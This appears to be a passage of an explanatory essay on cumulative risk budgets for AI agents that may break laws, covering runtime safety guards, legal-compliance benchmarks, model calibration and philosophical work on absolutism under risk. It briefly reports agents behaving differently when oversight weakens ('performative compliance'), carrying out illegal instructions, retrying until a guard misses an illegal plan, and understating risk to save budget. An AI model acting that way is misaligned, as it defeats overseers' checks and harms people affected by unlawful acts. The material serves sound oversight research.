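On long runs, the worst-case bound can reach 100% even when every individual doubt is small. The furniture agent's doubts add up to 25% a month, so the bound would be 100% after four months unless the firm could specify how the doubts are related. To limit the whole run, the owner must also define the unsafe state to include any earlier leak. If the definition covers only the file that the agent is about to send, each new file gets a fresh 30%.

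The bound is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it. A firm can estimate a redaction tool's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers, but a hundred tests without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often.

### Predicting what the agent will do next

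Two other guards try to recognise a dangerous course of action early. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) records many runs, reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often the agent moves from one situation to another. In a household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next situation 31 times, which gives a probability of 17%. The guard uses such probabilities to calculate how likely the rest of the run is to stay safe, and it intervenes when the result falls below a threshold. Each calculation covers only the future, so a series of checks can allow more total risk than any single check. The same problem arises when an agent replans and resets its limit.

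In simulated household tasks, a version of the guard that prompts the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. A stricter version that halts the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to give one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and then create a public link to it. Each step can look routine, but together they expose confidential data. The guard combines the scores with a form of noisy-or, then allows, holds or blocks the action. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe long runs and took 25 milliseconds per call. In a live test, its safety rate was 72.92%. Lin and colleagues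 set the thresholds using only safe runs, which controls how often the guard interrupts harmless work but not how often it misses a hazard.

### What the proofs cover

| Guard | Quantity it limits | Proved result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Tail cost of the next call, in cost units | No bound on the probability of a violation | Not applicable |
| Opoku and Banahene | Probability that a run fails and the guard accepts it | At most the target, averaged over possible sets of past runs | Past and future runs are exchangeable, and the audit is correct |
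| Rahman and colleagues | Violation rate within each role | At most that role's limit, averaged in the same way | Past and future fields are exchangeable, with enough of them in each role |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Worst-case probability of an unsafe state | The calculated bound is never too low | Input probabilities and tool rules are correct |
| Wang and colleagues | Predicted probability of a future violation | With enough recorded runs, the learned model is probably close to the true one | The chosen facts capture what matters for safety |

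DreamGuard is missing from the table because its case rests on tests.

Most of these experiments concern security or physical safety, such as whether an attack succeeded, a file could leak or a robot did something dangerous. Opoku and Banahene's tests concern failures in retrieving information and answering questions. Only Wang and colleagues' experiments involve legal rules. Their guard predicted violations of traffic law in driving simulations and, at a threshold that caused no false alarms, gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead. Traffic rules suit this approach because a car's position and speed largely determine whether it has broken one. The furniture firm has no comparable measurement for its cancellation fee. To certify a 1% limit by the conformal method, it would first need at least 99 past runs that someone had correctly judged legal or illegal.

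## Estimating and adding up doubts about legality

To use a cumulative budget, an agent needs a probability that each act is illegal and a rule for adding up these probabilities. The right rule depends on why the agent is in doubt.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about law

Suppose the furniture firm starts advertising to American customers by text message. The agent may have doubts about facts, such as whether a customer is a minor, has opted out or has given up a number that now belongs to someone else. It may also have doubts about the law, such as whether a statute covers text messages.

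Factual doubts are often nearly independent, since one customer's age has no bearing on another's. A single fault can still cause many factual errors at once, for example if a faulty import deletes every opt-out from March. A legal doubt, by contrast, is the same for all similar acts, so if a statute covers the first of a thousand similar messages, it covers the rest too.

American courts disagree about one such question. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people sue if they receive more than one "telephone call" within twelve months in breach of the federal do-not-call rules. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that a text message is not a telephone call under this provision. In January the appeals court for California and other western states had held that a text can be a call. One National Law Review article, *Text Messages and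 the TCPA*, treats the rulings as a direct conflict. Another, *Seventh Circuit Holds TCPA Do-Not-Call Claims Do Not Cover Text Messages* (2026), points out that the western court was interpreting a different subsection with different wording.

The July ruling also left some questions open, because it decided only who may sue. Federal agencies can still act against unwanted texts, so a text may be illegal even where its recipient can't win a lawsuit over it. An agent that judges legality by predicting the outcome of recipients' lawsuits could therefore mistake an illegal text for a legal one.

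A legal doubt can also change for every message at once. Courts long relied on the Federal Communications Commission's view that the do-not-call rules allow suits over texts. But in 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the agency's reading in private lawsuits (Mondaq, *Seventh Circuit Issues First-in-the-Nation Appellate Court Decision*, 2026), which reopened the question for every firm that sends marketing texts.

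### A hundred messages

Suppose the agent sends a hundred texts, each with a 1% chance of being illegal. The doubts may be a hundred separate factual ones, or they may all turn on one legal question, much as the hundred photographs could all depend on one supplier's licence:

| | Separate factual doubts | One legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one violation | 63% | 1% |
| Expected number of violations | 1 | 1 |
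| Average number of violations, if there are any | 1.6 | 100 |
| Chance of more than four violations | 0.3% | 1% |
| Total charged under the union bound | 100% | 100% |

The union bound is 100% in both cases, so it overstates the probability of a violation by a factor of 100 when the doubt is shared.

A limit on the probability of any violation has the opposite fault. With a 1% limit, the agent could not send even two texts that each carried a separate 1% doubt, but it could send a million whose legality depended on the same 1% doubt. The chance of any violation would still be 1%, but if the texts turned out to be illegal, there would be a million violations.

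A limit on the expected number restrains the million texts, but it treats the two columns of the table as equal, and the difference between them may matter a great deal to the firm. The plaintiff in the July case sought up to $1,500 per text, according to National Law Review's *TEXTS AREN’T CALLS!* (2026). At that amount, the expected damages are $1,500 in both columns. With separate doubts, the firm has a 0.3% chance of owing more than $6,000. With one legal question, it has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing $150,000, which could bankrupt it.

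### Charging once for each question

An obvious remedy is to charge the budget once for each legal question, however many acts depend on it, and separately for each factual doubt. This still gives a valid upper bound. A message can be illegal only if a legal question has the bad answer or the agent has a fact wrong. Let q_1, …, q_K be the probabilities of a bad answer to each of K legal questions, and let f_1, …, f_n be the probabilities of a factual mistake in each of n acts. Then

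Pr(any violation) ≤ q_1 + … + q_K + f_1 + … + f_n.

Suppose the hundred texts share a 1% legal doubt, and each also has a 0.1% chance of going to someone who has opted out. Counting the shared doubt once gives a total of 1% + 100 × 0.1%, or 11%. Counting it for every message would give 110%. If the doubts are otherwise independent, the true probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999^100, or 10.4%. In the furniture agent's ordinary month, counting the doubt about the cancellation clause once reduces the total from 25% to 16%, close to the true probability of about 15%.

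But once the agent has counted the legal doubt against its risk budget, it can send more texts without counting that doubt again. The owner therefore also needs to cap the number of acts that depend on an unresolved legal question. The cap should reflect how much damage an unfavorable answer would do, even if that answer is unlikely. If the firm could survive a bill of $15,000 and each illegal text might cost $1,500, the cap is ten. If the harm falls on customers instead, the cap should not be based on what the firm can afford.

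Someone also has to decide which acts raise the same legal question. To save its budget, an agent might ask "Is our marketing lawful?" and make one deduction for its photographs, texts and discounts. That is legitimate only if the deduction covers the chance that *any* part of the marketing is unlawful. When the agent is unsure whether two questions are really one, it should split them, because wrongly splitting only uses more of its budget than necessary, while wrongly combining them makes it exceed its true limit without noticing. The texts would need several deductions, because automated campaigns can fall under a different subsection, state laws add their own rules, and courts in California may not follow the court in Illinois. If a new ruling reopens a question, the agent also needs a new estimate before it sends more texts.

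### What legal advice is worth

The agent has to check each customer separately to resolve the factual doubts, but one good legal opinion can cover every message. A $500 opinion costs $5 per text for a hundred texts and 5 cents per text for ten thousand. This partly answers O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that asking human lawyers every time would make agents inefficient. An agent that records the answers needs a lawyer only once per question, although unusual work will keep raising new questions.

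Advice usually reduces a doubt without removing it. Suppose a practice has a 1% chance of being illegal, and the firm's lawyer objects to 90% of illegal practices but also to 5% of legal ones. If the lawyer approves it, the chance that it is illegal falls to

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.11%.

If the lawyer objects, the chance that the practice is illegal rises to about 15%. The agent would then presumably drop the practice, even though it is probably legal. A second lawyer's approval would not cut the risk tenfold again if both lawyers relied on the same mistaken reading.

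Advice may also help the agent least in the most uncertain cases, where it needs help most. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports that forecasts of lawsuits improve most for cases that are already relatively clear. In the most uncertain cases, the useful part of a forecast is its uncertainty, which identifies disputes that need legal judgment rather than statistical prediction.

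Some legal questions may have no settled answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". His method assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it, and most critics have attacked only the second assumption. If there is no single correct answer, a 1% chance that an action is illegal can only be a forecast of what a court will decide.

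### Checking a very small probability

All these sums assume that the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a developer claims that an agent breaks the law in fewer than 1 in 10,000 acts of some kind. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials would be 0.9999^n. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

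n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

The formula Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend for measuring a tool's failure rate gives the same answer when there are no failures. To show that a violation rate is below p, the developer needs about 3/p trials with no violations. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 trials, and a single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000.

At a hundred doubtful acts a month, the furniture agent would take 25 years to complete 30,000. A lawyer would have to check each one, because an act can be illegal even if nobody complains. If all 30,000 were texts sent under one statute, they would test the firm's opt-out list 30,000 times but the reading of the statute only once. To test the agent's legal judgment to this standard, the developer would need 30,000 separate legal questions with known answers.

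Related trials carry less information than independent ones, even when they are not identical. For *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 requests for AI agents, expanded them into 600 variants and ran each variant ten times. Treating the results as independent, they estimated GPT-4.1's rate of lawful behaviour at between 45.7% and 53.2%. Allowing for related trials succeeding or failing together widened the range to between 40.2% and 58.8%. About a sixth as many independent trials would have produced this wider range.

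The estimate is also valid only if the agent behaves in its real work as it did in the tests. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", where an agent has learned to look lawful under evaluation and behaves differently when oversight weakens. Clean trials of such an agent don't support the claimed rate, however many are run.

Larger probabilities are much easier to check. If an agent rates 1,000 unrelated acts at 1% each, about ten should prove illegal, and twenty or more would be strong evidence that its estimates are too low. A cautious owner might therefore treat any estimate below 0.1% as 0.1%, the level that about 3,000 trials with no illegal acts can support. But a hundred routine acts would then count as a 10% risk against the budget.

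### How well models state their confidence

Language models are poor at stating probabilities as precisely as a risk budget requires. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence levels stated by chat models without a separate reasoning stage were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models. If an agent rounds a 0.2% risk down to zero, it can repeat the act indefinitely without using any of its budget. If it rounds the risk up to 5%, the risk it counts adds up to 100% after twenty acts. On a set of questions graded by difficulty, models were also more overconfident on the harder ones.

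ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about law in particular, and had each model state its confidence. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than random guessing with suitably modest confidence.

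Even a good Brier score would not show that a model can estimate small risks accurately. If an act has a 1% chance of being illegal and the model estimates 0.01%, its expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. But the agent would then count only a hundredth of the act's actual risk against its budget.

The accuracy of the probability also depends on how a developer obtains it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of getting a model's probability that the first of two answers was better, using 490 pairs of answers. One method read the probability from the model's internal scores for its next word. In the group of pairs with the lowest probabilities, the average was 3%, but the first answer was better 31% of the time. The other method asked the model for a probability. The average in its lowest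 group was 17%, and the first answer was better 12% of the time.

### How well models recognise illegal acts

Lichkovski and colleagues gave seven models innocent requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of trials and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant European law made almost no difference. The results are somewhat uncertain because Lichkovski and colleagues discarded trials in which the model did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of trials in one category.

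Newer models also did badly in a harsher test. In *no frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) tested 12 models on ten simulated jobs in which the agent could reach its goal only by breaching the EU's AI Act or its data-protection law. In one, a customer-service agent with orders to sell upgrades dealt with an elderly woman worried by routine notifications from her device. Three AI judges assessed each run, and people, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts. Across more than 3,000 runs, average compliance ranged from 7% for the worst model to 54% for the best, Claude Opus 4.7. When a manager asked for an analysis of employees' engagement that required inferring their emotions, every model failed in every run.

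These figures come from tests in which another AI played the user and pressed the agent to do the illegal act, sometimes after reading its private reasoning. The agent had no instruction to obey the law, so the figures do not estimate how often an agent breaks the law in ordinary work. In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the foundation named the jurisdiction, supplied the statutes and gave examples of the exact breaches to avoid. Average compliance with the law rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. As one reader objected, the agents still had orders to do the illegal act, so the test partly measures which of two conflicting instructions they follow.

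Both benchmarks measure what an agent does, which may differ from what it believes about the law. In one simulated job, Claude Opus 4.7 questioned an unlawful instruction every time but still carried it out in 8% of runs. Its probability estimates might have been good enough for a budget if a separate program had enforced the limit.

Models have improved quickly on tests of legal knowledge and on law exams, but applying the law to a new dispute is harder for them. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the knowledge questions correctly when it could look up sources,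 but its written ruling scored only 37 out of 100. The grades another model gave differed substantially from the human examiners', so a developer can't safely replace the lawyers in an audit with a second model.

A budget also depends on the agent noticing when it lacks the relevant law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on lists of possible legal authorities that left out the one the court had relied on. Most generative models picked a listed authority anyway, some in more than four out of five cases. The most cautious specialised decision model did so in fewer than one in three. Combining the strongest generative model with a specialised one halved its wrong citations. Calibrated probabilities let the user choose how cautious the system is, but they do not make its answers correct.

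Asking several models whether an act is legal adds little protection if they share the same errors. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on disputes that had divided judges. The models agreed with the court's decision 46% to 54% of the time, and more often with each other than with the court. These models are now old, and low accuracy is unsurprising on questions that split judges. But agreement between models is weak evidence that an act is legal if they learned from similar texts.

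### Searching for plans that look safe

An agent's estimates can be unbiased for the plans it considers and still be too low for the plans it chooses. Suppose every available plan has a true 1% chance of being illegal, and a typical error makes an estimate twice or half the true figure. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, the result depends on how many plans it compares:

| Plans compared | Typical estimate for the chosen plan | True risk |
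|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 1% |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. An agent that makes fifty such choices, comparing a hundred plans each time, would count about 9% against its risk budget, but its actual chance of at least one violation would be 39% if the plans' risks are independent. The table shows an extreme case, because real plans differ in their true risk, so a search also finds some that are safer. The bias is greatest when errors in the estimates are large compared with the real differences between plans.

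A similar problem arises when an agent searches for the most profitable plan whose estimated risk fits the budget, because some plans will fit only because the agent has missed a legal problem. The developer could correct for this by raising low estimates according to how often similar estimates have proved wrong. That requires a record of plans found by searching, since estimates for ordinary acts may be wrong much less often. A separate checker can also reassess the chosen plan, but this helps only if the checker doesn't tend to miss the same problems as the agent.

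A guard that lets the agent try again after each refusal creates the same bias. Suppose the guard misses 10% of illegal plans, its mistakes are independent and the agent proposes only illegal plans. The chance that at least one illegal plan gets through is 10% with one attempt, 27% with three and 88% with twenty. The owner should therefore limit the number of attempts and measure the guard's error rate over a series of attempts rather than one proposal at a time.

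## Whether a cumulative budget resolves the conflict between permitted acts and forbidden totals

Suppose an agent's probabilities are accurate and it has used nearly all of its risk budget. The next act may be no riskier than any of the fifty it has already taken, so how could those be permissible if this one is not? This question predates AI agents and arises for anyone who believes that some kinds of act are always wrong but often has to act without knowing whether an act is of that kind.

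### Three ways to apply a prohibition under uncertainty

*Absolutist* moral theories hold that certain kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives as examples Immanuel Kant's prohibition on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe's on knowingly punishing the innocent, and Robert Nozick's on violating people's rights against coercion. Anscombe's view clearly forbids a judge to punish a defendant he knows is innocent, but it is less clear how it applies to a judge who thinks there is a 3% chance that the defendant is innocent.

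Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolutists have no good answer for the second judge. Let p be the probability that an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer sets out three options:

- Forbid the act whenever p is above zero. This rules out almost everything, since any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten making.
- Forbid the act only when p is 1. The prohibition then almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
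- Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. Forbid the act whenever p is above t, and let its consequences decide when p is below t.

An absolutist might try to avoid this problem by forbidding only things that a person can be sure of, such as her own intentions. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but he may know that he does not intend to kill any. Huemer replies that this still leaves uncertainty. If it is always wrong to harm the innocent intentionally but sometimes right to harm the guilty intentionally, a person who means to harm someone must still decide how sure she has to be of his guilt.

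### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

That leaves a per-act threshold. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* retells an example that Smith and Jackson use against it. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Under her moral theory, she must shoot a skier who means to kill but is absolutely forbidden to shoot one who is unaware of the danger, and she cannot tell which kind they are.

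Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Taken separately, each shot is permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the sniper may not shoot both. This is the *agglomeration problem*, in which two acts are each permitted but doing both is forbidden.

Huemer argues that the result breaks a plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". For any person S and any acts A and B:

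- if S may appropriately do A whether or not S does B,
- and S may appropriately do B whether or not S does A,
- then S may appropriately do both.

The principle applies only to acts that are each appropriate whether or not the other is performed. Huemer imagines Susan, who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off if she cuts both. Each cut is appropriate only if she does not make the other, so the case is not a counterexample to the principle.

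A cumulative budget turns the sniper's case into one like Susan's. With a budget of 5%, shooting the first skier uses 4% and leaves about 1%, which is too little for the second. She may shoot either skier, but only if she does not shoot the other. Neither condition of the principle holds, so it no longer follows that she may shoot both, and this removes the contradiction.

But the two cases differ because cutting the red wire changes what happens when Susan cuts the blue one, whereas shooting the first skier changes nothing about the second, who is just as likely to be guilty and is about to kill the same ten people. The second shooting depends on the first only because of the budget. Anyone who adopts a budget therefore needs to explain why earlier risks should count against a later act.

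Absolute requirements lead to the opposite puzzle. Huemer describes a donor who thinks that creating an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of help for the poor. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance of producing a masterpiece just below the threshold at which funding art outranks helping the poor. Each gift alone looks like a mistake, yet the two together exceed the threshold. Here too, adding up the probabilities removes the contradiction, because whether the donor should make the first gift then depends on whether the donor makes the second.

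### How permission comes to depend on the past

Under a budget, two people with the same evidence about the same act can get different verdicts because one of them took more risks last month. The order of events matters too. Suppose a doctor with a 5% risk budget sees a patient with a rash, and treating it has a 4% chance of doing harm. The next patient will die without a treatment that carries the same risk. If the doctor has treated the rash, she is not allowed to save the second patient. If the patients had arrived in the opposite order, she would have saved the dying patient and left the rash untreated. A doctor who knows that both are coming can keep her budget for the dying patient, but often nobody knows which cases are coming.

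Huemer considers applying the threshold to whole sequences of acts, which amounts to a budget, and rejects the idea. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. This standard is far stricter than any real court's, but if every conviction carried about that much risk, the total would reach 5% after about a thousand convictions, and the courts would then have to stop convicting anyone. A large society could keep its courts open only by setting the standard of proof or the permitted total absurdly high.

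A large court system could sensibly have a larger risk budget, but an absolutist would find this hard to defend. Setting the budget's size requires weighing the good that the courts do against the innocent people they will punish, and absolutists reject that kind of trade-off. A firm can defend a larger budget more easily if it sets the budget for its own reasons and doesn't claim that the number follows from the wrongness of the acts.

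Huemer also asks whose risks should count. If a jury has to count the risks every other jury has taken, the standard of proof rises towards certainty with each trial. If each jury counts only its own, then one jury may convict when it is 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. The second jury's defendant has done nothing to earn the extra protection. Members of the same jury may even need different standards, depending on their previous jury service.

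The jury example is persuasive because each defendant has a claim to the same treatment as the others. It is a weaker objection to a budget for acts that nobody has a claim to. The furniture agent wrongs nobody if it leaves a photograph out of the catalogue because it used up its allowance on earlier ones. But if it refuses a later customer a refund that it gave to earlier customers in the same position, the later customer could fairly complain.

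### Risks to different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson in 2008, and Lee-Stronach explains their view in *Morality Under Risk* (2018). On some moral theories, an act is wrong because it violates the rights of a particular person. Each skier has a right against being shot, but the two together don't have a further right as a pair. The sniper may therefore shoot both as long as the risk to each is below the threshold. The 7.8% is the chance of wronging at least one of them, and on this view neither skier can complain about that combined risk.

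This justifies keeping a separate account for each person at risk, but accounts are still needed. Lee-Stronach takes his objection from a later paper by Smith and Jackson. A patient has three life-threatening conditions, and each treatment has a small chance of harming her. If each chance is 4%, a 5% threshold permits every treatment. But the chance that at least one of them harms her is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, so the conflict between permitted acts and a forbidden total recurs even when one person bears all the risk.

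A defender could count the three treatments as one act, whose risk would exceed the threshold. Lee-Stronach objects that this is ad hoc unless there is an independent reason for counting that way, and he expects other cases to need further repairs. For example, if groups as well as individuals can have rights, the sum of the risks matters again.

In the furniture agent's case, the risk to any one victim can depend heavily on how many people own the photographs. If sixty photographers each own one of the month's sixty pictures, none faces more than a 0.2% risk of infringement. If one picture agency owns them all and the doubts are independent, the chance of violating its rights at least once is 11%. The view is also of little help with laws that protect nobody in particular, such as a duty to file a tax return.

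Huemer has a different objection to limiting only the risk to each individual. A soldier in a just war can end it in one of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it costs. Suppose the limit on the risk to any one innocent person is 10%:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
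| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | Allowed |

The rule forbids the first tactic, which is plainly the least bad, and allows the soldier to kill a million people as long as he picks them by lot. Limits for each person therefore need to be combined with a limit on the total. A budget for the expected number of victims would forbid the attack on the city, but it would need another rule alongside it to permit the shooting.

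### Removing the riskiest options first

Patrick Hawley's reply, also from 2008, is closer to a budget. As Lee-Stronach describes it, the agent first eliminates every option whose probability of violating the prohibition exceeds a threshold t, then chooses among the rest by some other rule, such as maximising expected utility. For the sniper, "shoot both" is an option with a 7.8% risk, so she eliminates it and chooses between shooting one skier and shooting neither.

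Lee-Stronach objects that the first step can eliminate every option. Suppose a doctor has to treat thirty patients, each with either Drug A or Drug B. For each patient, there is a 90% chance that A would cure them and B would harm them, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The threshold is very lenient and rules out only options with more than a 95% chance of violating a norm. One norm forbids harming a patient, and another forbids using the drug that is more likely to do harm.

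The chance that Drug A harms none of the thirty is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Giving everyone A therefore has a 96% chance of harming somebody, and the doctor must rule it out. Giving everyone B is even more likely to do harm. Giving some patients A and others B would certainly break the second norm. The doctor has no permitted option left, although giving everyone A is obviously best.

The verdict changes abruptly with the number of patients. If the doctor has 28 patients, she may give them all Drug A, even though the chance of harming someone is 94.8%. Adding one more patient raises that chance to 95.3% and leaves her with no permitted option.

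The conflict in this case arises only because the doctor has to treat everyone. If she could turn patients away, she could treat 28 and stay within the limit, as a budget would require. That would still be hard to justify to the other two, who have the same 90% chance of a cure.

### Two impossibility results

A later article, Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty*, replaces such examples with proofs. They apply to what he calls *Option Absolutism*, the view that an act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities settle whether it is absolutely forbidden, whatever the alternatives are. A fixed per-act threshold is an example. He proves that no such view can meet all of these conditions:

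- *Action Guidance*: every act that matters morally is either permissible or impermissible, and never both.
- *Permissible Risk*: some acts with a chance of violating the prohibition are permissible.
- *Impermissible Risk*: some acts that are not certain to violate it are impermissible.
- *Moral Separability*: how much one feature of an act matters never depends on its other features.
- *Moral Equivalence*: acts that are morally equivalent are equally permissible, so it makes no difference whether one describes a person's conduct as a single course of action or as a series of acts.

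The proof starts with an act that carries a permissible risk, then adds more such acts. Each act stays permissible whatever the others are, by separability. The whole series is then permissible under a single description, by equivalence. But a long enough series is as risky as some act that the view forbids. The series is therefore both permissible and impermissible, which contradicts the first condition.

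A budget avoids this contradiction because the second step of the proof does not hold under it. Whether a later act is permissible depends on the earlier ones, so a series can be impermissible even though each of its acts would be permissible alone. Lee-Stronach anticipates replies in which the threshold varies with the situation, and says they must avoid being "objectionably ad hoc". The same demand for an explanation arose in the sniper's case.

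His second result is harder to avoid with a budget. It replaces separability and equivalence with *Moral Dominance*, the principle that when a person must do one of two otherwise equally good acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible. Lee-Stronach's thesis describes a doctor who must choose between Drug C, which is normally too dangerous to use, and Drug D, which is certain to kill. A rule that forbids Drug C whatever the alternatives must forbid it here too, although it is the patient's only chance.

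A budget has the same fault when little of it remains. Suppose an agent has 0.5% left and must choose between an act with a 2% risk and one with a 20% risk. The budget forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the first. The agent needs an additional rule to compare them, and that rule would not be a plain limit on risk.

### Ranking the options

Lee-Stronach's own solution, *Relational Absolutism*, allows an act's alternatives to help determine whether it is absolutely forbidden. The view might forbid any act that is more wrongful than another available act. On that version, the doctor should give Drug C because it is better than Drug D. She should also give all thirty patients Drug A, which would harm three of them on average, compared with 27 for Drug B.

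The simplest way to rank risky acts, which Huemer favours, is to weight the reason against an act by the probability that it is of the forbidden kind. If certainty would be a reason of weight W, a probability p is a reason of weight p × W. Two 4% risks together then count twice as much as one, and there is no threshold. But this gives up absolutism, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite W. Lee-Stronach proves this more generally. The method also leaves the total risk unlimited, as does a fixed penalty per expected violation.

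Lee-Stronach offers two other rankings to keep the prohibition absolute. The first is *lexicographic*, meaning that the agent compares options by how well they respect the prohibition and considers their other benefits only to break ties. This prevents any benefit from justifying a violation, but if a completely safe option exists, it also rules out even a one-in-a-billion risk of a violation, which is close to forbidding all risk.

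Lee-Stronach's thesis deals with this by letting the agent ignore possibilities that are improbable enough, which brings back a threshold and a version of the agglomeration problem. He imagines an official who will raise a speed limit only if she can ignore the possibility that people drive carelessly. Carelessness on weekdays is unlikely enough to ignore, and so is carelessness at weekends, but carelessness at some point in the week is not.

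He answers that the official has not yet decided what she is worried about. If she wants to protect particular groups, such as children who are out at weekends, she should consider each period separately. If she wants to avoid extra deaths, whoever the victims are, she should ask only whether people are careless at any time. Either choice gives her one consistent answer, but she has to base the choice on her moral theory. The owner of an agent faces a similar choice between limiting the risk to each customer and limiting the chance of any violation.

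### When benefits have a ceiling

Lee-Stronach's second ranking keeps ordinary expected values but caps the total value of lesser goods. In his example, saving a life is worth 10 units, and each additional cured headache adds less than the last, at a rate that keeps their total below 10. Saving a life for certain therefore beats curing any number of headaches. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so curing thousands of headaches, which may be worth 5, can beat it.

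It also implies a kind of cumulative budget. Suppose each violation subtracts 10 from the value of an agent's conduct, all the good it does is worth at most 1, and it evaluates its whole career as one course of action. A career without any risk is worth at least zero, so the best career must be too. Expected violations can therefore subtract at most 1 from the best career, which limits their expected number to 0.1. Such an agent gradually stops taking risks because further good adds almost nothing to the total. This gives a reason to count past acts, which a bare limit does not.

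But the argument works only if the agent evaluates its career as a whole, and Lee-Stronach shows that this is a separate problem. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to cure headaches, rather than to a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life, and then receives another $1,000. If the headaches he has already cured count, curing more is worth only about 0.001, so he should try to save the life, since the attempt is worth 0.1. If the count starts again from zero, curing headaches is worth 5 again, so he should cure more of them.

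Starting from zero every time is strange because a donor who pays in monthly instalments would get the full value of the first few cured headaches each month, making the instalments worth more than a single payment that cures the same headaches. Never starting again is also strange because the value of curing a headache today would depend on what the donor did decades ago, or even on what other people did centuries ago if what matters is the total number of headaches cured by anyone.

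Lee-Stronach discusses Seth Lazar's suggestion that past acts should count when they affected the same people. A donor who helps the same group twice may be unfair to those still waiting. Lee-Stronach doubts that this supports a strict priority of lives over headaches, because the welfare each donation brings does not shrink. Still, Lazar's idea gives a principled reason to keep a separate account for each person affected, as the case of the three treatments also suggested.

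### Judging each choice by itself

Tarsney defends the threshold itself by deriving a number from a principle called *stochastic dominance*. This is meant to answer the common complaint that any particular number is arbitrary, since it is hard to believe that a 27% chance of breaking a promise is fine while 28% is forbidden. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational whatever one's attitude to risk.

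His example is a man with a ticket to a big game who may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. If he did not promise, he would rather see the game. If he did, keeping the promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. The table gives the chance that each option turns out at least as well as the outcome on the left:

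| Outcome, from worst to best | Paint (50% chance of a promise) | Game (50%) | Paint (49%) | Game (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Painting, with no promise | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Seeing the game, with no promise | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

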